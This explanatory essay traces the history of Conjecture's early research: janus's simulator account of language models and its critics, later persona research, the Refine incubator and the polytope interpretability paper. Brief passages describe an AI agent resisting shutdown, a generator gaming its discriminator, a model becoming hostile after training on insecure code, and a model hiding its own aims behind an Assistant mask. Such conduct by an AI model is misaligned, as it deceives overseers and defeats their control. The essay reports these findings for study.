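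Other established categories fitted GPT no better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the term "oracle" for an AI that gives true answers, but training rewards GPT for predicting what people would write, including their mistakes. A genie carries out commands, and a tool performs a specific task. GPT can do both, but these are only two of the many things found in text that it can do.

The alternative that janus proposed comes from how a language model produces text. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token:

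$$p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

A program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text is like the state of a small world, and the model is the rule that moves this world forward one step. The model is what janus calls a simulator, and whatever unfolds in the text is a simulacrum. Simulacra can be characters with goals, several people arguing, or things without goals, such as a weather record.

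The essay compares the model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and a student who fails it, so the exam tests the student and not the laws. Likewise, a wrong answer from GPT shows what one simulacrum can do, and a different prompt may produce one that does better.

For example, a Reddit user asked a model a question and got a dumb answer. The user then told it to simulate a super-smart version of itself, and the first thing it wrote was correct. As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* explains, the model was at first completing a text about the question, while the new prompt set up a text in which a smart AI answers it.

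This is only an anecdote, and repeating a question sometimes produces a better answer by luck. An earlier experiment by janus is firmer evidence. GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like an online tutorial for Python's sorting function. According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the introduction to a collection of janus's essays, such prompts got better results than OpenAI had reported when it released the model.

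Janus traced GPT's lack of a single goal to its training. During training the model reads real text and incurs a penalty of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some context people write "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent. If the model gives "yes" a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

$$-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q).$$

This is 0.61 at *q* = 0.7, rises to 0.76 at *q* = 0.9 and becomes infinite at *q* = 1. The model does best by matching the real frequencies, whereas an agent maximizing its accuracy would always answer "yes".

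This training also doesn't reward the model for influencing what comes next, because the model only assigns probabilities to existing text and never generates any. An agent that cared about predicting well might steer conversations towards predictable subjects or resist being switched off, but janus saw no reason to expect either from GPT.

For contrast, the essay describes an image generator trained to fool a second network. It drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands, which are hard to draw convincingly. Because the generator controlled what it drew, it could avoid the difficult cases.

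From this, janus concluded that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own capability. The essay calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. It assumes that training gave the model the objective of predicting text, but janus left open whether training does this. If it does, alignment researchers have to ask which characters a model simulates, what goals those characters have, and how a prompt selects them.

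### Where the idea came from

The simulator account has several links to EleutherAI. *Janus*, a playful profile on gwern.net, says that janus first appeared on EleutherAI's Discord server in 2020 and was an administrator there. It also calls janus a founder of Conjecture, which does not match the company's own list of founders, so the profile is weak evidence by itself.

The essay's acknowledgements and footnotes are more reliable. Leo Gao, one of EleutherAI's founders, gave feedback on a draft. One passage responds to the writer Gwern Branwen, who had said on the EleutherAI server that anyone who uses GPT for long enough begins to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. In janus's view, there was no evidence for such an agent, and adding one was like treating physics as an agent that cares about obeying its own laws. The essay also draws on nostalgebraist, the inventor of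 the logit lens, who had complained that OpenAI's tests badly understated GPT-3's abilities.

Janus learned about language models mainly from GPT-3, the closed model that EleutherAI was trying to copy. According to the *Preface*, janus had been an amateur researcher in optics, then spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3, first through the game AI Dungeon and later through direct access. Janus also built Loom, a program that shows several continuations of a text as branches and lets the user choose which to follow. *Link to Language models are multiverse generators* describes an earlier essay on janus's blog that compared language models to the laws that drive a branching universe.

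Others had similar ideas, including the philosopher David Chalmers, who soon after GPT-3's release compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents. EleutherAI probably contributed a place to argue with other people who knew these models well. Conjecture then paid someone with no formal background in the field to turn those arguments into an essay, which is in keeping with EleutherAI's spirit.

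### Objections and the company's verdict

The essay was popular and drew 91 comments. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, later reviewed it and called its core thesis wrong. He relied on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. For example, the internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who wrote the list could start from the primes and multiply them, which is easy, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor each number to predict what follows.

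Habryka concluded that a good predictor must do a lot of thinking that is not simulation. He compared it to an actor, who considers the historical period and which scenes will be hard to perform, although the character thinks about neither. He had seen readers draw two conclusions that do not follow from the essay: that language models could not become superhuman at various tasks, and that models trained only on prediction could not be aware of their situation.

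Steiner replied that the essay makes no claim about what happens inside the network. He read it as saying that the text is the simulated world and GPT supplies the rule for changing it, with no miniature Earth running inside. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, turned the idea into a method for predicting a model's output, which was to work out which real process most likely produced the text so far and then what that process would produce next. He thought this was a good approximation for models trained only on prediction, but obvious to anyone who had used them.

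Habryka objected that such a method merely restates the training task. One could equally say that AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, will choose the moves most likely to win. Steiner had a good answer, which was that AlphaZero will not go on playing like Magnus Carlsen if someone gives it the first 20 moves of one of his chess games. A language model does continue in the style of its prompt, so the simulator account distinguishes the two. The account survives Habryka's criticism as a description of behaviour, but it does not justify conclusions about mechanism. Joe Collman, another commenter, worried that readers would take "GPT is a simulator" as a premise and deduce GPT's properties from it instead of testing for each one.

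Steiner himself doubted that simulation was safe in the cases that matter most. Simulating a person who writes a diary is harmless, but a character who quickly finds a cure for Alzheimer's disease would have to reason in ways no human does. Researchers would know little about what else such a character might do.

One of the essay's examples was also wrong. Janus cited Decision Transformer as evidence that a predictor can outperform the examples it learns from. The model was said to have achieved record results after training on random behaviour. A researcher who had tested it replied that the original paper used random data only in a toy problem. In the researcher's own experiments, training the model on random data gave 4 percent of the performance achieved with expert data. Janus promised a correction.

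In November 2022, Leahy and colleagues said they hoped the essay had sharpened people's intuitions, but reported that experienced alignment researchers, who already had their own understanding of GPT-like models, did not find it helpful. They also thought they had overinvested, with months of work leading to a single main output. The company had done the opposite of what EleutherAI's members were used to, which was writing up ideas quickly and informally.

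Janus had presented *Simulators* as the start of a series and warned that the rest might never appear, but some more specific posts did follow. *Mysteries of Mode Collapse* examined why further training makes a model's output less varied. The post first attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Janus later added a correction because the OpenAI model in question had not been trained with RLHF. LessWrong's index of the company's posts, *Conjecture (org)*, also lists *Searching for Search*, which janus wrote with Nicholas Kees.

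### The simulator account in 2025 and 2026

RLHF soon made part of the account out of date. Developers build chatbots by further training a model that has learned to predict text, partly with RLHF, in which the model generates answers and is rewarded for good ones. Janus argued that GPT has no stake in the consequences of its output because it never generated text during training, so the argument does not cover chatbots. The *Preface* acknowledges this and adds that janus has since turned to the personalities and welfare of chat models.

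The distinction between a model and its characters has lasted better. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, the first phase of its training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They say others, including janus, had the idea before them.

Much of the evidence they discuss dates from 2025. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The persona account's explanation is that someone who plants security flaws unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is following instructions.

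Another group found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour. The feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. This is better evidence than janus had, because it connects the behaviour of a trained assistant to something the model had already learned about characters in ordinary text.

Newer research has also found that assistant training gives one character a special place, whereas Janus described a model that would run any character as readily as another. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares a model's internal activations when it plays many characters, and finds that they differ mainly along one axis, which is how closely they resemble the default Assistant. Marks and colleagues add that this axis exists before assistant training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. *The Assistant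 as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that models with assistant training can recognise their own writing, while models trained only on prediction cannot.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites janus for the hypothesis that pretraining teaches models to simulate personas. It raises the concern that if later training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many people, the Assistant may inherit values its developers never intended.

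Researchers still disagree about how much the characters explain. Marks and colleagues describe two possibilities and do not know which is closer to the truth. The network may only run the character, which holds all the goals, or it may have aims of its own and play the Assistant as a mask. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum essay, argues that persona theory is an incomplete model of present AI and will remain so for future systems, and that Anthropic is probably taking a risk by relying on it to make superintelligence safe. Habryka had raised much the same doubt about *Simulators*, and that doubt matters more now that a leading developer uses the idea.

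### The epistemology team

Shimi led the work on the history and philosophy of alignment. Conjecture called this work epistemology, the study of how people come to know things. In the agenda, the company promised to map the different approaches to alignment, translate between them, return to ideas that researchers had abandoned too soon and propose new ones. It hoped this would make the field more varied, and that knowing history would put the field's current assumptions into perspective.

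It was reasonable to have such a team study how scientists in other fields had made progress with poor evidence, because nobody in 2022 could experiment on the systems that most worried alignment researchers.

One result was *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, which the LessWrong index dates to 6 June 2022. The title borrows the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's phrase for the habit of checking a field's unexamined assumptions. Shimi also developed an idea he called unbounded atomic optimization, and he used both ideas in teaching new researchers.

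Leahy and colleagues wrote that the team's posts had explained why alignment is hard and needs many angles of approach, and had clarified much of the company's own strategy. But the founders judged that, by the standard of solving the problem, the work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". The company soon narrowed its own approach. In the same retrospective, the founders said they still believed in a broad portfolio of bets, but that with limited money it made sense to concentrate on one unifying agenda.

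### Refine

Shimi named the incubator Refine. For the sake of variety, he wanted researchers with radically different agendas of their own, comparable to established figures such as Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy. In April 2022 he wrote that he would select for initiative and an interest in neglected kinds of evidence, and that experience in alignment could even be a drawback if it came with fixed ideas. Leahy promised that the incubator would have nothing to do with the company's products and that participants could work on whatever they found useful to the field.

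Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* describes the design, which borrowed from start-up incubators such as Y Combinator. Participants would spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and the epistemology of alignment, then ten weeks producing ideas, getting feedback and writing. Established researchers would judge the results, and Conjecture would help the participants find grants or jobs. The Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grant-maker, paid for the first cohort, which ran from August to October 2022 and began in France.

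The five participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, writing quickly and posting on set days. *Refine*, LessWrong's index of these posts, includes one by Paul Bricman on testing alignment proposals against risk scenarios and one by a participant called zeshen on treating AI safety as an engineering safety problem.

Shimi assessed Refine in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). By the end, two participants were pursuing research ideas of their own, though not radically new ones, and a third was still developing an idea. The fourth had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow. The fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this as "0/5" against the original target.

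Shimi blamed the recruitment first. Refine had advertised mainly on websites and chat servers for effective altruists and rationalists, so its applicants were alike in many ways, and it was never going to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He also faulted the selection. Most participants scored well on the traits that independent research demands, such as a tolerance for its emotional and material difficulties, but each needed to improve on at least one. He also thought he should have begun with a thorough tour of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in people's ideas. Instead, he often spent his mentoring time translating ideas into a relevant form.

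The score is weak evidence of whether the method could have worked. Even if each participant had a one in five chance of founding a radically new agenda, which would be remarkably high, a cohort of five would produce none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Three months is also little time to found one. All five participants said that they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

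Shimi's stronger reason for stopping Refine was that he no longer believed in its goal of training people to find new directions. That goal left the hardest question, what someone needs to do to solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought his epistemology team could work on that question directly, and that other programmes, above all SERI MATS, were already training researchers well. Leahy and colleagues agreed that Refine had done more to bring people into the field than to produce research, and they planned no second cohort.

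| Promised in April 2022 | Published |
|---|---|
| Series on language models as simulators | *Simulators*, followed by separate posts such as *Mysteries of Mode Collapse* |
| Locating and editing facts | Some direct edits to model weights, in Black and Millidge's post of November 2022 |
| Automatic labelling of neurons or circuits | A trial with GPT-3, in the same post |
| Algorithms behind in-context learning | *Searching for Search*, on a related question |
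| History and philosophy of alignment, with a series on pluralism | Separate posts, including *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* |
| Incubator for conceptual researchers | Refine: one cohort, about 25 posts and Shimi's assessment |

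## The polytope lens

Conjecture's interpretability team spent much of the company's first six months on the basic question of which parts of a network researchers should try to interpret. Most of the field studied single neurons or directions. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues instead proposed regions of activation space, which they called polytopes. They posted the work on the Alignment Forum on 23 September 2022 and issued it as a paper in November. Black and Sharkey shared first authorship, and the nine other authors included Leahy and Alfour.

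### Why neurons and directions fall short

Single neurons are the natural place to start when interpreting a neural network. For about a century, most neuroscientists studied the brain neuron by neuron, and they successfully identified cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving patches and cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Researchers have also found neurons in artificial networks that respond to one kind of feature, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds. Black and colleagues show one in InceptionV1, an image classifier often used in interpretability research, that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe also to boats. A neuron in a medium-sized GPT-2 responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

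Directions avoid part of this trouble, because a combination of neurons can respond to just one thing even when each neuron responds to several. On this view, the direction of an activation vector represents the meaning, and its length represents something like strength or certainty. The view had a good record by 2022. Researchers had used it to work out how InceptionV1 detects curves and then rebuilt the curve detectors by hand.

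"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" describes two problems with treating features only as directions. One is that a network that stores features in superposition depends on its nonlinear units to suppress the interference between them, and a description based only on directions omits this step.

The other problem is scale. In a purely linear network, doubling the activations in one layer would double all the class scores and leave their ranking unchanged. But in a real network, doubling them can turn later neurons on or off, which changes the directions in later layers. Scaling up the activations for a photograph of a cougar caused InceptionV1 to classify it as a cheetah.

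A cheetah is at least another big cat, and the researchers did not want to abandon directions. They thought a direction probably keeps its meaning only within some range of lengths. The directions view does not specify that range, and they hoped polytopes would.

### How ReLU neurons divide up a space

A ReLU neuron with weights **w** and bias *b* switches between on and off at inputs **x** where **w**·**x** + *b* = 0. These inputs form a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The neuron is on to one side of this boundary and off to the other. The weights set the boundary's tilt and the bias sets its position.

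A layer of neurons draws many such boundaries, which cut the space into convex pieces. These are the polytopes, and some of them extend forever in one direction. No neuron changes state inside a polytope, so the layer applies one affine map there, meaning that it multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. With one hidden layer, the network computes

$$y = W_2 D\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

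where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Within a polytope $D$ stays the same, and the input passes through the single matrix $W_2 D W_1$.

Two neurons are enough to show this. Let $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$, $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$ and $y = h_1 - 3h_2$. The boundaries are the lines $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, and they make four polytopes:

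| Code | Region | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | both inputs below 1 | $y = 0$ |
| 10 | only $x_1$ above 1 | $y = x_1 - 1$ |
| 01 | only $x_2$ above 1 | $y = 3 - 3x_2$ |
| 11 | both inputs above 1 | $y = x_1 - 3x_2 + 2$ |

The code in the left-hand column, called a spline code, shows which neurons are on. Inputs of the form $t \times (2, 1)$, with $t$ positive, all point the same way and differ only in length. At $t = 0.4$ the input is (0.8, 0.4), the code is 00 and the output is 0. At $t = 0.9$ the input is (1.8, 0.9), the code is 10 and the output is 0.8. At $t = 3$ the input is (6, 3), the code is 11 and the output is 5 − 6 = −1. If a positive output meant "cat" and a negative one "dog", increasing the length from $t = 0.9$ to $t = 3$ would change the classification from cat to dog.

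Later layers add boundaries that bend wherever they cross a boundary from an earlier layer. A spline code that covers several layers identifies both a region in the activation space of the first of those layers and the path that an activation takes through the rest. GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons in each MLP, so a code for three layers has 9,216 digits.

In principle, *N* neurons could make 2^*N* polytopes. The real number is lower, partly for simple geometric reasons (three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, not eight), but it is still far too large to study polytopes individually. The paper therefore groups polytopes with similar codes, measuring similarity by the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two codes differ. Neighbouring polytopes differ by one neuron, so the network usually applies similar maps in them. On this account, a feature is a group of nearby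 polytopes with similar maps.

The Hamming distance is only a rough guide to how much the map changes. In the example, going from 00 to 10 changes the slopes of the output from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and going from 10 to 11 changes them to (1, −3). Each step has a Hamming distance of 1, but the second change is three times as large because $h_2$ enters the output with a weight of −3. The authors assume that no neuron has unusually large weights. In the forum discussion, one of them agreed that without a limit on the weights, crossing a single boundary could change the map by any amount.

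The geometry was not new, and the authors say so. Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton had described the regions in 2010, and Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues had clustered the codes of a small digit-recognition network in 2015. The authors relied most on Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk, who in *Mad Max* (2018) and related papers treat deep networks as splines, functions made by joining simple pieces. In their theory, each unit outputs the largest of several affine functions:

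$$z(x) = \max_{r=1,\dots,R}\,(a_r \cdot x + b_r).$$

ReLU has two pieces, one of which is always zero. Balestriero and Baraniuk also extended the theory to smooth units such as GELU, which have no sharp boundary between on and off. They replaced the ones and zeros with probabilities, so the affine map at each point becomes a weighted blend. GPT-2 uses GELU, so its polytopes have blurred boundaries, but Conjecture's team converted its codes to ones and zeros.

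The team built on this theory, which language model researchers had largely overlooked, by trying to use it to interpret large networks. They also made three testable predictions.

### Clusters in InceptionV1 and GPT-2

If polytopes are the better unit, a polysemantic direction should pass through several regions that each have a single meaning. To look for such regions, the authors first ran images through InceptionV1 and text through GPT-2 small. They grouped the resulting activations with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points without a preset number of clusters. For GPT-2 small, they took six tokens from each 1,024-token passage and used all 3,072 activations of an MLP layer for each token. For InceptionV1, they used every channel at one fixed position in the image.

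Most of the clusters appeared to be monosemantic. Some in InceptionV1 contained particular kinds of animal, and some in GPT-2 contained strings of DNA or, in later layers, particular emotional states. Clustering the spline codes instead of the activations put "http" together with "https" in early layers and grouped synonyms for the patients in a medical trial in later ones. Other clusters contained decimal points, references to figures and tables, or spans of time.

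The authors were mildly surprised that the codes worked so well, since turning activations into ones and zeros seems to discard their size. Their explanation is that each digit of a code is also an inequality. Thousands of inequalities together confine an activation to a small region, which preserves much of the information about its size.

This is weak evidence for polytopes in particular. The paper shows examples and reports that most clusters were monosemantic, but it gives no count and no comparison with regions drawn another way. The authors write that any small enough region of activation space should have one meaning, and that any algorithm that groups nearby points should find such regions. If so, the result does not depend on where the polytope boundaries are.

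In a related comment, a forum reader wanted to see the values along one polysemantic direction fall into separate clusters, each with a clear meaning. The reader thought this would be much more surprising than a model giving similar texts similar activations, which is easy to believe. Another reader, who had tried HDBSCAN on GPT-2's embeddings, said the software's maintainer had warned against using it directly on data with as many as 768 dimensions. The paper apparently used it on data with four times as many.

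The paper includes one test that could have produced evidence against the directions view. The researchers took activations from layer 4 of GPT-2 small and extracted 64 directions using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the data as sums of a few fixed patterns, with no subtraction. If a strong version of the polytope theory were right, even these directions would change meaning from one polytope to another. For each direction, they measured how closely every activation aligned with it, and coloured the activations by the cluster their spline codes belonged to. A polysemantic direction would have had several unrelated colours among its closest matches.

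But most of the directions were largely monosemantic. The researchers found such directions in InceptionV1 too, and concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes in a layer.

The plots show only the activations closest to each direction and leave out the smallest clusters, so a direction could still have a mixed meaning at lower values. The paper's review of earlier research describes how this problem had misled people about neurons in BERT. Still, the NMF test compares the two views more directly than the clustering does, and its results favoured directions.

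### Boundaries between image classes

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" also predicts that training puts more polytope boundaries between things of different kinds than between things of the same kind. This is because boundaries between overlapping feature directions can prevent one feature from activating another, and because networks need boundaries to separate classes that no straight cut can separate.

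For example, suppose the points −1 and 1 belong to one class and 0 belongs to another. No single threshold separates them. But ReLU(*x* − 0.5) + ReLU(−*x* − 0.5) maps −1 and 1 to 0.5 and maps 0 to 0, so a threshold of 0.25 separates the classes. The boundaries of these two neurons lie at 0.5 and −0.5, between the classes. A network could also use ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), which has its boundary at 0, in the middle of a class, so the prediction could have turned out to be false.

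The researchers tested this by comparing pairs of images in InceptionV1. They divided the Hamming distance between the two spline codes by the Euclidean distance between the two activation vectors, which gives the number of boundaries per unit of length. Dividing by distance matters because images of different classes have activations that lie further apart, which alone would put more boundaries between them.

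The density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes (t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶), but not in an untrained copy of the network. The gap was larger in layers closer to the output, as the authors had expected. Early layers respond to lines and curves, which two photographs of dogs may not share, while later layers respond to fur and faces.

The tiny p-value suggests that the difference is not due to chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference, which the authors describe as small. Their chart's axis starts at 80 percent. The p-value may also be too low, because the test treats every pair as independent even though one image can appear in many pairs.

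The untrained network is also a doubtful comparison. The authors report in an appendix that it produced the same output for every image, perhaps because of its normalisation layers, and that they had not investigated why.

Two further checks gave less clear results. The authors drew a heat map of boundaries on the plane through three images' activations in a late layer's 40,768-dimensional activation space, and boundaries were densest between the three. They also moved gradually from one image's activation to another's and counted the boundaries nearby. In an early layer, the density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed most, but the authors call this trend relatively weak. Averages over 200 paths showed a similar rise in early layers, which they attribute to the path leaving the range of typical activations, and that is different from crossing between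 two meanings. In later layers, the density fell along the path instead.

Boundaries and classes are therefore related in InceptionV1, but a researcher could not use the boundaries to find where one class ends and another begins.

### Scaling an activation

To test the prediction about scale, the researchers returned to the cougar example. If polytope boundaries mark the range in which a direction keeps its meaning, the predicted class should change where scaling a vector moves it across many boundaries. The researchers scaled activations in an early layer of InceptionV1 and tracked the class scores and the local density of boundaries.

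They found that the density of boundaries peaked about halfway between the original vector and the origin. The peak appeared in every direction they tried, even for random noise, but not in the untrained network. The boundaries seem to form a shell around the origin. Further out, a growing vector crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class kept changing. They accepted that the evidence only partly supported their prediction. The boundaries seemed to mark the shortest length at which a direction keeps its meaning, but not the longest.

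The two-neuron example behaves in the same way. Along the path $t \times (2, 1)$, the last boundary is at $t = 1$. After that the code stays at 11 and the output is

$$y = (2t - 1) - 3(t - 1) = 2 - t,$$

which changes sign at $t = 2$, well inside the polytope. The cause is the constant in the affine map. Doubling the input doubles $x_1 - 3x_2$ but leaves the 2 as it was, and so the balance between them changes. The authors expected directions to be unaffected by scale within a polytope, but that holds exactly only if the constant is zero. They suggest a compatible explanation for InceptionV1, which is that large activations can move a long way even when the maps hardly change.

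So the classification can change from cougar to cheetah without crossing a dense set of polytope boundaries. These boundaries mark the inner edge of the range of validity the authors set out to find, but not its outer edge.

### LayerNorm and the case for directions

In the forum discussion, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had given feedback on the project, raised a different difficulty about scale. Transformers, unlike InceptionV1, apply LayerNorm every time a layer reads from the residual stream, which rescales the vector to a roughly fixed length. This does no harm if features are directions, because a rescaled feature is still the same feature, but if features are polytopes, rescaling could move a vector into the wrong one. The amount of rescaling also depends on everything else in the stream, which makes it hard for the model to control. Nanda therefore expected training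 to strongly favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes.

The authors replied that this seemed reasonable and that they had not thought much about LayerNorm in this context. They pointed out that a network can have both. If every boundary passes through the origin, scaling up a vector never moves it out of its polytope, so polytopes are practically directions. But they wrote that each layer is still nonlinear, and that an explanation probably has to account for that somewhere.

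Nanda answered that proponents of the directions view had never claimed that networks are linear. A linear network can only mix existing meaningful directions, not create new ones. As Nanda understood it, the nonlinear units turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and the researcher's job is to explain how. Every ReLU network, even one with random weights, manipulates polytopes, so the question was whether thinking in polytopes makes a trained network easier to understand.

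The paper's experiments did not settle this central issue. They show that the polytopes exist and have some relation to meaning, but they do not include a case of someone using polytopes to explain a computation that was hard to explain with directions.

A later forum post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* (July 2023), worked out Nanda's point for a single MLP layer. LayerNorm sends all vectors with the same direction to the same point, so they all undergo the same affine map. The post uses "monosemantic" only in this narrow sense. In the two-neuron example, if a step before the neurons rescales every input to length 3, $t \times (2, 1)$ becomes (2.68, 1.34) for every positive $t$. The code is then always 11 and the output about 0.66, so scaling can no longer flip the answer.

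The protection fails when a second feature is present. Adding (2, −1) to (2, 1) gives (4, 0), which becomes (3, 0) after rescaling, with code 10. A commenter on the post pointed out this limit, and the post's author agreed. The author also proposed rotating a normalised vector slowly towards a chosen direction and measuring how smoothly the layer's output changes. If the output changed smoothly, researchers could largely ignore polytopes in transformers.

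Around the start of December 2022, ten weeks after proposing polytopes as a basic unit, Conjecture published a post on LayerNorm. *Re-Examining LayerNorm* called both directions and polytopes "unhelpful, or even harmful" for understanding what normalisation does to a network's representations. Normalisation preserves a vector's direction but bends flat surfaces, including polytope boundaries. It is also nonlinear, and a network whose only nonlinear step is LayerNorm can learn to recognise handwritten digits.

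### From regions to features

Other readers asked what one could do with polytopes. One wanted to take what photographs of sunny days have in common and combine it with a photograph of a duck, to get a duck on a sunny day. If features are directions, addition does this, but it was not clear what the equivalent would be for regions.

One of the authors answered that this was among the main questions to solve before polytopes could be really useful. A cluster has one meaning only at some level of description, and that meaning may itself combine concepts, such as "duck" and "sunny", that clustering cannot separate. The author suggested looking for directions among the spline codes, which would represent paths through the network, but expected these to interfere with one another, so adding them would not always work.

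Another reader doubted that polytopes added anything to the study of the functions a network computes, because one can directly measure how much a function changes between two points without counting the boundaries in between. This also works for smooth units. The authors agreed that there are many ways to see why scaling disrupts a network, and said the experiment was aimed only at a directions view with no stated range of validity.

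In "Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens", the researchers wrote that they were "not sure" whether the benefits of using polytopes outweighed the drawbacks. They compared clustering to describing each activation with a single entry from a large dictionary, when a good description would let several entries be active at once. A sparse dictionary of directions therefore seemed to them a crucial but incomplete step, because each combination of entries interacts differently with the nonlinear units. They hoped someone would eventually combine such dictionaries with polytopes.

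Two months later, Leahy and colleagues at the company were harsher, calling the current practical utility of polytopes "negligible". They wanted interpretability research to produce new affordances, meaning concrete things people could do differently, and the paper had not produced any. They also wrote that polysemanticity was lower at the level of polytopes, which goes a little further than the experiments, since these had not measured it at either level.

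### Linear regions in research from 2025 and 2026

Most interpretability research has continued to use directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis the most prominent proposal for unifying the field's methods. Under this hypothesis, a hidden state is the sum of one vector for each concept present. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that any model whose parts communicate through linear maps must have directions with a stable meaning. This is close to Nanda's position in 2022, but it relies more on the residual stream's linear interfaces than on LayerNorm.

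The opposite case has also become stronger. *The world inside neural networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model that represents a car's position. Moving in a straight line between the activations for two positions led through "voids" where the model's output was garbled, or made the car jump to a different place. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* had raised concerns about this kind of hidden limit on where a direction is valid, though Goodfire attributes it to the curved shape of the representation, not to ReLU boundaries.

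Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, come closest to what the polytope paper hoped for. They divide a model's activation space into up to 32,000 overlapping regions and describe an activation by its region and its position there:

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$ and $W_k$ holds ten local directions. Some regions are broad, such as one for films in which the local directions separate genres. Others are narrow, such as one for the word "National" in its various uses. Complex concepts such as emotions cover several neighbouring regions.

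They tested the method on two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Pushing an activation towards the centre of a region usually steered the model's output better than using sparse autoencoder features, often scoring about twice as high for coherence and relevance. The method also beat one strong supervised technique on five of eight tasks that tested locating where a model represents a concept.

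These results show a practical use for regions, which Conjecture's retrospective had found missing, but they only partly support the polytope lens. Shafran and colleagues find regions by looking at where activations cluster, without using the on–off boundaries of neurons. The idea of using local directions inside regions worked, but it didn't require spline codes.

The polytopes have lasted better as mathematics. *SplInterp* (2025) applies the theory to sparse autoencoders, the main tool for finding directions in activation space. These small networks rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and they also divide activation space into polytopes. In one common type, which keeps only the *K* strongest of *d* entries, each choice of *K* entries has its own region and its own affine map, so four entries with *K* = 2 give six regions.

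Those regions form what geometers call a power diagram, which assigns each point to the centre with the smallest squared distance after subtracting a weight for that centre. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, find the same structure in a language model's output layer. They define a concept as the region where one token has the highest score. If $W_j$ is a token's vector in the output matrix and $b_j$ its constant, the centre is $W_j/2$ and the weight is $b_j + \lVert W_j\rVert^2/4$. The reason is a line of algebra:

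$$\lVert z - \tfrac{1}{2}W_j\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert W_j\rVert^2 - b_j = \lVert z\rVert^2 - (W_j\cdot z + b_j).$$

Since $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is the same for every token, the token with the highest score has the smallest value on the left. In the earlier logit lens example, "Paris" is at (1, 1), "London" at (1, 0) and "cheese" at (0, −1). For the final stream (1, 2), their values on the left are 2, 4 and 7, so the stream lies in the region for "Paris".

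Ma and Wolfinger then trace these regions in the transformer, treating attention as a jump between otherwise separate piecewise linear paths. This addresses the polytope paper's open question of how to handle attention, which makes the activations of different tokens interact. They use the result to identify the concept in a hidden vector at any layer, without extra training. They also say that counting regions does not by itself make a network interpretable, which is a fair criticism of much of this literature.

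Other researchers do count regions, but for different purposes. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) uses them to measure how complex a network is. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses spline theory to study how unusually large activations affect a model's resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool it.

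The polytope paper asked whether adversarial examples work by crossing many boundaries at once. In related work in 2024, Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and colleagues reported that late in training, regions move away from the training data and towards the borders between classes, and that networks then become much harder to fool. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) repeats the test with a stronger attack and finds that much of the robustness disappears. The link between polytope boundaries and meaning, which was statistically clear but small in InceptionV1, has thus remained hard to use.

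### What the project took from EleutherAI

Three of the eleven authors, Black, Leahy and Alfour, had ties to EleutherAI. The other eight, including Sharkey, were not among its known leaders. The project therefore had two leads, one from EleutherAI and one Conjecture had brought in. Leo Gao of EleutherAI commented on the work.

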